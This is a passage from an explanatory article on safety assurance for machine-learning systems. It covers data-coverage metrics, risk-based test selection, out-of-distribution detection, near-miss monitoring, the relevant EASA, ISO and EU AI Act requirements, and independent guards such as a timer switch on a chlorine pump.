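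The National Academies also want a separate team to specify and collect the test data. If several teams write requirements independently and largely agree, that is some evidence the requirements are sound. But the report lists better tools for specifying data among the research gaps, so engineers still rely on judgement to specify much of it.

### Choosing cases by risk

Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, tested risk-based selection on 1,000 camera frames from urban driving. A language model suggested dangerous conditions, and a manual review reduced them to six "slices" that software could tag automatically. Each slice received a weight:

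weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Exposure is how plausible it is that the condition will occur in use, detectability is how easily the system should handle it, and overreliance is the danger that good average results make people trust the system too much. A frame's score is the sum of the weights of its slices. A frame with a small pedestrian (0.15), a crowd (0.08) and a person partly hidden by a vehicle (0.23) scores 0.46.

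Hüger picked 200 of the 1,000 frames at random and the 200 with the highest scores. A pedestrian detector missed at least one pedestrian from a tagged slice in 34.0% of the random frames and 98.5% of the high-scoring ones.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks because only 366 of the 1,000 frames belonged to any slice and failures outside the slices did not count, so a random selection could be expected to reach at most about 37%. The detector missed 95.5% of pedestrians in the random frames and 87.3% in the high-scoring ones. That difference may arise because several tags depend on the detector's output. If it detected no pedestrians in a frame, the frame could not receive the tag for a small pedestrian or a crowd.

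Selecting frames also can't add conditions that the pool lacks. Only two of the 1,000 frames showed night and three showed glare, so both conditions stayed rare. The language model had also listed pedestrian crossings as a possible slice, but Hüger left it out because the software could not tag crossings reliably. Hüger's method handles such gaps by stating alongside the results which slices have too little evidence.

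### Checking behaviour between training examples

No specification can list every possible input. The National Academies note that safety therefore depends on assuming smoothness, which means that the model's response to an input between two training examples should lie roughly between the correct answers for those examples.

Dietterich proposes checking this directly. Take two neighbouring training inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and let *f* be the trained model. The largest departure from a straight line between them is

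max over *α* from 0 to 1 of | *f*(*αx*₁ + (1 − *α*)*x*₂) − [*αf*(*x*₁) + (1 − *α*)*f*(*x*₂)] |

Suppose a model predicts braking distances on dry asphalt, and its training data include speeds of 10 and 20 metres per second. The correct distances at those speeds are about 7 and 29 metres, so a straight line between them gives 18 metres at a speed of 15. The correct distance at 15 is 16 metres, so a good model departs from the line by about 2 metres. A model that predicts 45 metres departs from it by 27, which indicates an error. Engineers have to choose a tolerance that allows for the curve in the true relationship.

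The idea is harder to apply to images, because averaging the pixels of two street scenes produces a blend that no camera would record. In a second talk, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), Dietterich suggests interpolating between descriptions of the scenes, such as the positions and speeds of the vehicles. A computer would find each training case's closest neighbours, about as many as the scenario has parameters, and search all mixtures of these cases for the worst departure. Engineers would obtain the correct answer at that point, add it to the training data, retrain, and repeat until the search found no more failures.

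Dietterich presents this as a research proposal and warns that existing methods for calculating the bound may not scale. According to the National Academies, formal checks of neural networks still work only on networks far smaller than those used for perception. The bound also applies only to mixtures of training examples, so it could not cover how a weather model will respond to a storm stronger than any in its data.

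Collecting rare cases on purpose also distorts the average error. If half the training and test scenes contain snow, for example, that average no longer estimates the risk on ordinary roads. Dietterich suggests estimating that risk separately by simulating many dangerous cases and weighting them by their real probability. Testers of language models use the same method for rare answers.

### Counting combinations

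Engineers can compare a dataset with the specification. They first list the factors that matter and divide each into a few values. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) defines *t*-way coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of *t* values, each from a different factor, that appear in the data. Pairwise coverage is *t*-way coverage with *t* = 2.

Here is an invented specification for a driving dataset:

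| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Light | Day, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Road | Freeway, ramp, city street, country road |
| Traffic control | Signal, sign, cones, police officer |
| Nearest road user | Car, truck, cyclist, pedestrian |

Five factors with four values each have 4⁵ = 1,024 full combinations. The factors form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 160 value pairs. A dataset that contains 144 of these value pairs has 144/160 = 90% pairwise coverage.

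That figure can hide very different gaps. A dataset that contains every combination except those with snow lacks 16 of the 160 value pairs, because snow can combine with four values of each of the other four factors. Its pairwise coverage is 90%, even though it has no examples of snow. Even full pairwise coverage requires very little data. Each scene contains ten value pairs, so 16 well-chosen scenes can include all 160 pairs while lacking 1,008 of the 1,024 full combinations.

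The reason for counting pairs comes from software testing. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes that interactions between a few parameters cause most software failures. If two particular settings together always crash an ordinary program, a tester will find the crash the first time they try that pair.

A dataset with one picture of a cyclist in fog and 100,000 of cyclists in sunshine would get full credit for both pairs under simple coverage, which checks only whether each combination appears. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead count how often each combination occurs, because one training example may be too little to influence a learned model. In a pilot experiment with several older machine-learning methods, uneven frequencies sometimes improved performance and sometimes harmed it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect.

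*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) shortens the list by removing combinations that are physically impossible. It also allows engineers to exclude, or test more sparsely, combinations that seem implausible, irrelevant or less critical to safety. These exclusions depend on what the engineers expect. An engineer who had never seen a rolling roadblock might remove "freeway, police officer" as implausible, which would raise the coverage score without any new data.

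### Looking for groups with too few examples

A coverage percentage does not show which gaps to fill first. In *Coverage-based Data-centric Approaches for Responsible and Trustworthy AI*, Shahbazi, Erfanian and Asudeh instead search for the broadest groups with too few examples. They count a group as covered if the data contain more than a chosen number of its members.

In the driving example, a group can fix the value of any factor or leave it open, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible groups. Counting them all is wasteful because a dataset with too few snowy scenes also has too few snowy scenes at night, too few with cyclists, and too few in every other narrower group. A program that starts with broad groups can report "snow" and skip the 624 narrower groups within it. If the gaps are in very specific groups, starting with the narrowest groups is faster. Shahbazi and colleagues also describe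 a method that works in both directions, though no known shortcut is fast for every dataset.

Numerical factors need different treatment, because dividing ages into "young" and "old" could put people aged 35 and 36 in different groups. For these factors, an input counts as covered if at least *k* examples lie within a chosen distance of it.

Many image collections have no labels to count, and software that adds labels can be least accurate on the groups engineers are looking for. In a set of 3,000 faces with only 20 women, the best of three classifiers was 97.6% accurate overall, but only about 22% of the faces it labelled female were women. Labelling every face male would have been 99.3% accurate. Shahbazi and colleagues propose showing people batches of pictures and asking whether any belong to the rare group, so that one "no" rules out a whole batch.

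*Does the dataset meet your expectations?* (Parthasarathy and Johansson, 2020) compares the spread of conditions that engineers specified with the spread in the data. In its example, a collection of hand-drawn circles and squares, the specification called for many sizes, positions and levels of brightness, but most of the drawings were large, bright and centred.

### Full coverage with the wrong proportions

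Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires developers to show that their data are complete and representative, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). Data are complete if they span the combinations in the design domain, and representative if they follow the distribution prescribed for that domain.

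A dataset can satisfy the first requirement and fail the second. One measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*)

where *P* is the share of cases that the specification prescribes for each band of values and *Q* is the share in the data. Suppose engineers want half of all encounters between aircraft to be close in altitude and half far apart, but the data contain 95% close and 5% far. Both bands have examples, so band coverage is 100%, yet *D* = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) ≈ 0.83. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating anything from 0.5 upwards as a failure.

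The researchers applied the measure to 1.97 million rows of simulated data for an experimental collision-avoidance system. The data filled about 90% of the bands for relative altitude, but most encounters were within 500 feet, while the target extended to 2,800 feet. The divergence was 1.04, a clear failure. The same data scored "good" on a second measure, Cramér's *V*. The result therefore depends on the choice of measure and on the target, which the researchers based on expert judgement because they had no representative flight records.

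To avoid leaving out rare dangers, engineers can set a target that gives dangerous conditions a larger share of the data than they have in real life, but they must then justify that target.

### Does better coverage mean fewer failures?

The strongest evidence comes from robots trained in simulation. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) told a robot to put one of four objects in one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. Training on 16 tasks that together included every object-container, object-button and container-button pair led to 78.2% success on the other 48, compared with 78.6% after training on all 64.

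The total number of demonstrations was the same, so the robot saw four times as many per task in the smaller set. Comparisons within training sets of equal size give more direct evidence that pairs matter. In these comparisons, Wang and colleagues found that success on an unseen task generally rose as more of its pairs appeared in training. However, when one part of an instruction constrained another, varying each part's values was not enough, and the data had to show how the parts were related.

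Pairwise coverage performed less well for test sets. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about pictures. They changed the picture in five ways, such as blurring it, and the wording in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, giving 20 picture changes, 20 wording changes and 400 combinations. In one case, neither a slight blur nor a few misread letters alone affected the correct answer, "Black", but together they changed it to "Brown".

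For two Qwen models, between 26% and 29% of the questions that survived all 40 single changes failed under at least one combination, even though fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed. Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations to test:

| Choice of 25 tests | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| Cover every pair of values | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
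| Combinations that most often broke other models | About 80% |

Pairwise selection probably did worst because it uses many tests on slight changes that seldom cause failures. Also, 25 evenly spread tests have only about a 1 in 16 chance of catching a question that fails under just one of the 400 combinations. Selecting tests from records of earlier failures worked better, but it would not help with a weakness that no earlier model had. Even among questions that passed the 25 strongest tests, 11% to 14% failed under other combinations.

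Results for classifiers are also mixed. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used coverage to choose images of handwritten digits and obtained both robust training sets and demanding test sets. Other results vary widely between datasets. Coverage seems most useful when it counts the factors that determine the right answer, as in the robot tasks. In the storm-removal experiment, for instance, counting pressure readings by type of storm would have revealed the gap.

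### Scoring an unfamiliar input

Some gaps will remain after any amount of planned collection, so engineers add a detector for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike those in the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign reader for the European market to separate three problems:

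| Problem | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the design domain | A Chinese traffic sign | Do not operate there |
| Inside the domain, but with too little data | A rare European sign | Collect more examples |
| Enough data, but the model did not learn it | A sign lost through poor training settings | Change the training |

The National Academies call for a separate detector to recognize when a system has left its design domain, because this can happen without any new object appearing. A car limited to clear daytime freeways could check its position by satellite and use cameras to measure light and fog. To train such a detector, engineers need examples of all the ways the car could leave the domain. The detector will also make mistakes because the cameras and software it depends on make them.

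A detector of unfamiliar inputs typically works in four steps:

1. The model converts the input into features, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. The detector calculates a score. It may use the distance to the nearest training example, or −log *P*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is the estimated probability density of the training data at that point. Another option is the model's own lack of confidence.
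3. The detector compares the score with a threshold, which engineers set using familiar inputs kept out of training.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the system switches to a fallback.

The fallback depends on what the system can safely do. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it can approach slowly until the view improves. At night it can turn up its headlights. If the object is new and looks able to move, the car should leave it plenty of room.

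### Why near outliers are harder

A distant outlier, such as a photograph of a kitchen sent to a street-scene detector, differs from the training data in many ways. A near outlier, such as an unusual type of scooter, shares most of its features with familiar inputs. Suppose scores average 10 for familiar inputs, 12 for near outliers and 20 for distant outliers, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Near outliers would then be much harder than distant ones to distinguish from familiar inputs by score.

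| Familiar inputs wrongly flagged | Threshold | Distant outliers caught | Near outliers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.3 | More than 99.9% | 26% |
| 1% | 14.7 | 99.6% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 16.2 | 97% | 2% |

Engineers can catch more near outliers by lowering the detector's threshold, but this also causes more false alarms, and a car that braked for every one would be dangerous. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector flags 1% of familiar ones, a million inputs produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

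Parthasarathy and Johansson ran a small test with near outliers, generating circles and squares in sizes and positions that the drawings lacked. They used a classifier's lack of confidence to pick these out. The best detectors scored about 0.85, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Every test image was a plain circle or square, so this task is far simpler than recognising an unfamiliar vehicle.

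A network trained to tell cars from trucks needs only the features that separate the two, and those features may not capture what is new about a third kind of vehicle. Dietterich describes an experiment in which a network learned six of the ten classes in a standard image collection. The network spread the familiar classes outwards from the centre of its feature space. Most images from the other four classes stayed near the centre, but some landed among images from the familiar classes. If the network gives unfamiliar and familiar images nearly the same features, no distance threshold can separate them.

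Training on a much broader collection of images gives a network more features to work with, and Dietterich credits this approach with major improvements. Dietterich's example is a one-wheeled electric board, which a broadly trained network may represent differently from everything in its training images, even if none of them showed one. But Dietterich adds that no method is guaranteed to detect every novelty.

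Testing the detector has the same difficulty. Engineers can leave some known objects out of the training data and count how many the detector flags as new. The result predicts performance in use only if those objects resemble the unfamiliar inputs the detector later encounters, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this before deployment.

### Near misses and redesign

Monitoring a system in use can reveal problems that earlier steps missed. Dietterich recommends tracking the number of anomalies and near misses as measures of safety, because both can reveal a new kind of failure before anyone is hurt. For known hazards, engineers define a safety margin, such as two metres between a car and a pedestrian, and sensors record each breach. Such a log would capture many of the near misses that people seldom write about.

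Some near misses do not appear in the measurements. Suppose a pedestrian sees a car coming and jumps away, so that the car passes with more than two metres to spare. The recorded distance looks safe, although the car would have come too close if the pedestrian had stood still. Dietterich calls this a counterfactual near miss. To detect one, software would need a causal model of the scene to estimate what would have happened without the jump. The mathematics for such estimates exists, but Dietterich lists the detection method as future work.

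The National Academies describe an outer loop for acting on these records, in which engineers collect training and test data for each new kind of object, retrain the perception software, and change the planning software so that the vehicle responds properly. Waymo's school-bus fault suggests that retraining alone may not be enough, because the fault arose from how two parts of the software worked together. Dietterich therefore wants companies to keep the whole design process ready to resume after launch when a new hazard appears. A system might make small repairs itself, such as marking a new danger area for its route planner, while people handle changes to the design.

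### What standards and the law ask for

EASA's guidance is unusually specific about data coverage. According to Stefani and colleagues, developers should record requirements for the completeness and representativeness of all training, validation and test data, and trace the data's origins. The guidance also provides for statistical tests of how well the data match the prescribed distribution, and a check of pairwise coverage. It sets no numerical thresholds and gives no method for choosing the target distribution.

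AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring the safety of machine-learning components, asks developers to write data requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers harm that occurs without a broken part, such as when a working camera and its software misread a scene. Developers who follow it reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Its guidance is to specify, check and maintain datasets, and to analyze how their shortcomings could affect safety.

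Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data for systems the Act classes as high-risk to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The Article sets no minimum level of coverage. Article 10 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws.

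Under the Act's 2024 text, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check for amendments before relying on the original dates.

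### Factors nobody listed

A coverage score counts only the factors listed in its specification. The invented driving specification includes police officers but not whether something blocks the view of them, so a dataset could contain all 1,024 combinations and still lack the situation that caused one of Waymo's recalls.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), a paper on driving, measures coverage against the design domain. How well that domain covers the conditions a vehicle meets and has to cope with remains a question for future research.

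Experience in aviation suggests that this objection is serious. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that its systems meet their safety requirements. They trace the failures that occurred to requirements that did not deal with every hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not properly address the failure of a single sensor. Measuring a dataset better against its specification would not correct this kind of mistake.

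Independent teams may list different factors, unfamiliar-input detectors can respond to things that nobody listed, and near-miss records can add new factors later. Each method has the weaknesses already described, and some of these overlap. For example, the coverage count and the detector could both miss a factor that was not listed and did not vary in the training images.

### Models with no fixed domain

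General-purpose models present a more basic problem, because the method starts from a stated design domain. Dietterich says these models have one only when someone builds a narrow application on them. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the developer of a general model usually doesn't know where people will use it or what other equipment will surround it, which makes the usual hazard analysis difficult during development. They consider worst-case analysis one plausible approach.

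Users can't measure the coverage of a language model's training data, since the leading companies do not publish their training text. A hospital that wants to use a model can't count how often a rare drug reaction appears in that text. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary would not include that count.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can use them to measure the coverage of a safety test. *RACC* (2026) proposes identifying concepts in a language model's internal signals and counting which pairs of concepts a set of test prompts activates together. Researchers then don't have to list factors by hand. But some of the measures group concepts using a calibration set of prompts, so a danger absent from those prompts may have no group of its own. The method also measures the coverage of the tests,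 not of the training data.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that safety is always a property of a whole system in a particular setting. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of them. Similarly, a hospital could define a narrow use, such as drafting discharge letters for adult heart patients, and do its own analysis of the hazards. It could then build a test set that covers the relevant drugs and conditions, even without knowing the model's training data. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to the people building such applications.

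Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend guards, which are simple, separate devices or programs that keep a system within safe limits. Nuclear reactor operators, for example, can protect the core by monitoring a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without modelling everything inside the reactor. They find that the company and government safety frameworks they examined rely instead on adjusting the AI model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

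Suppose an AI controller runs the chlorine pump, and its training data contain no example of a voltage dip that resets the timer. A guard, such as a separate switch that cuts the pump's power after 60 seconds, would keep the water within its limit whether or not the AI has learned about voltage dips. If the AI would overdose the tank once in 1,000 runs, the switch fails once in 100, and the two failures are independent, an overdose would occur once in 100,000 runs. But a switch powered by the same generator might reset during the same dip, and it would then add very little protection.

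Guards work best when engineers can state and measure the safe limit. A hospital's software can block a suggested dose that exceeds the maximum for a drug. A guard against a letter that omits a rare drug interaction is much harder to build, because it would need information about that interaction.
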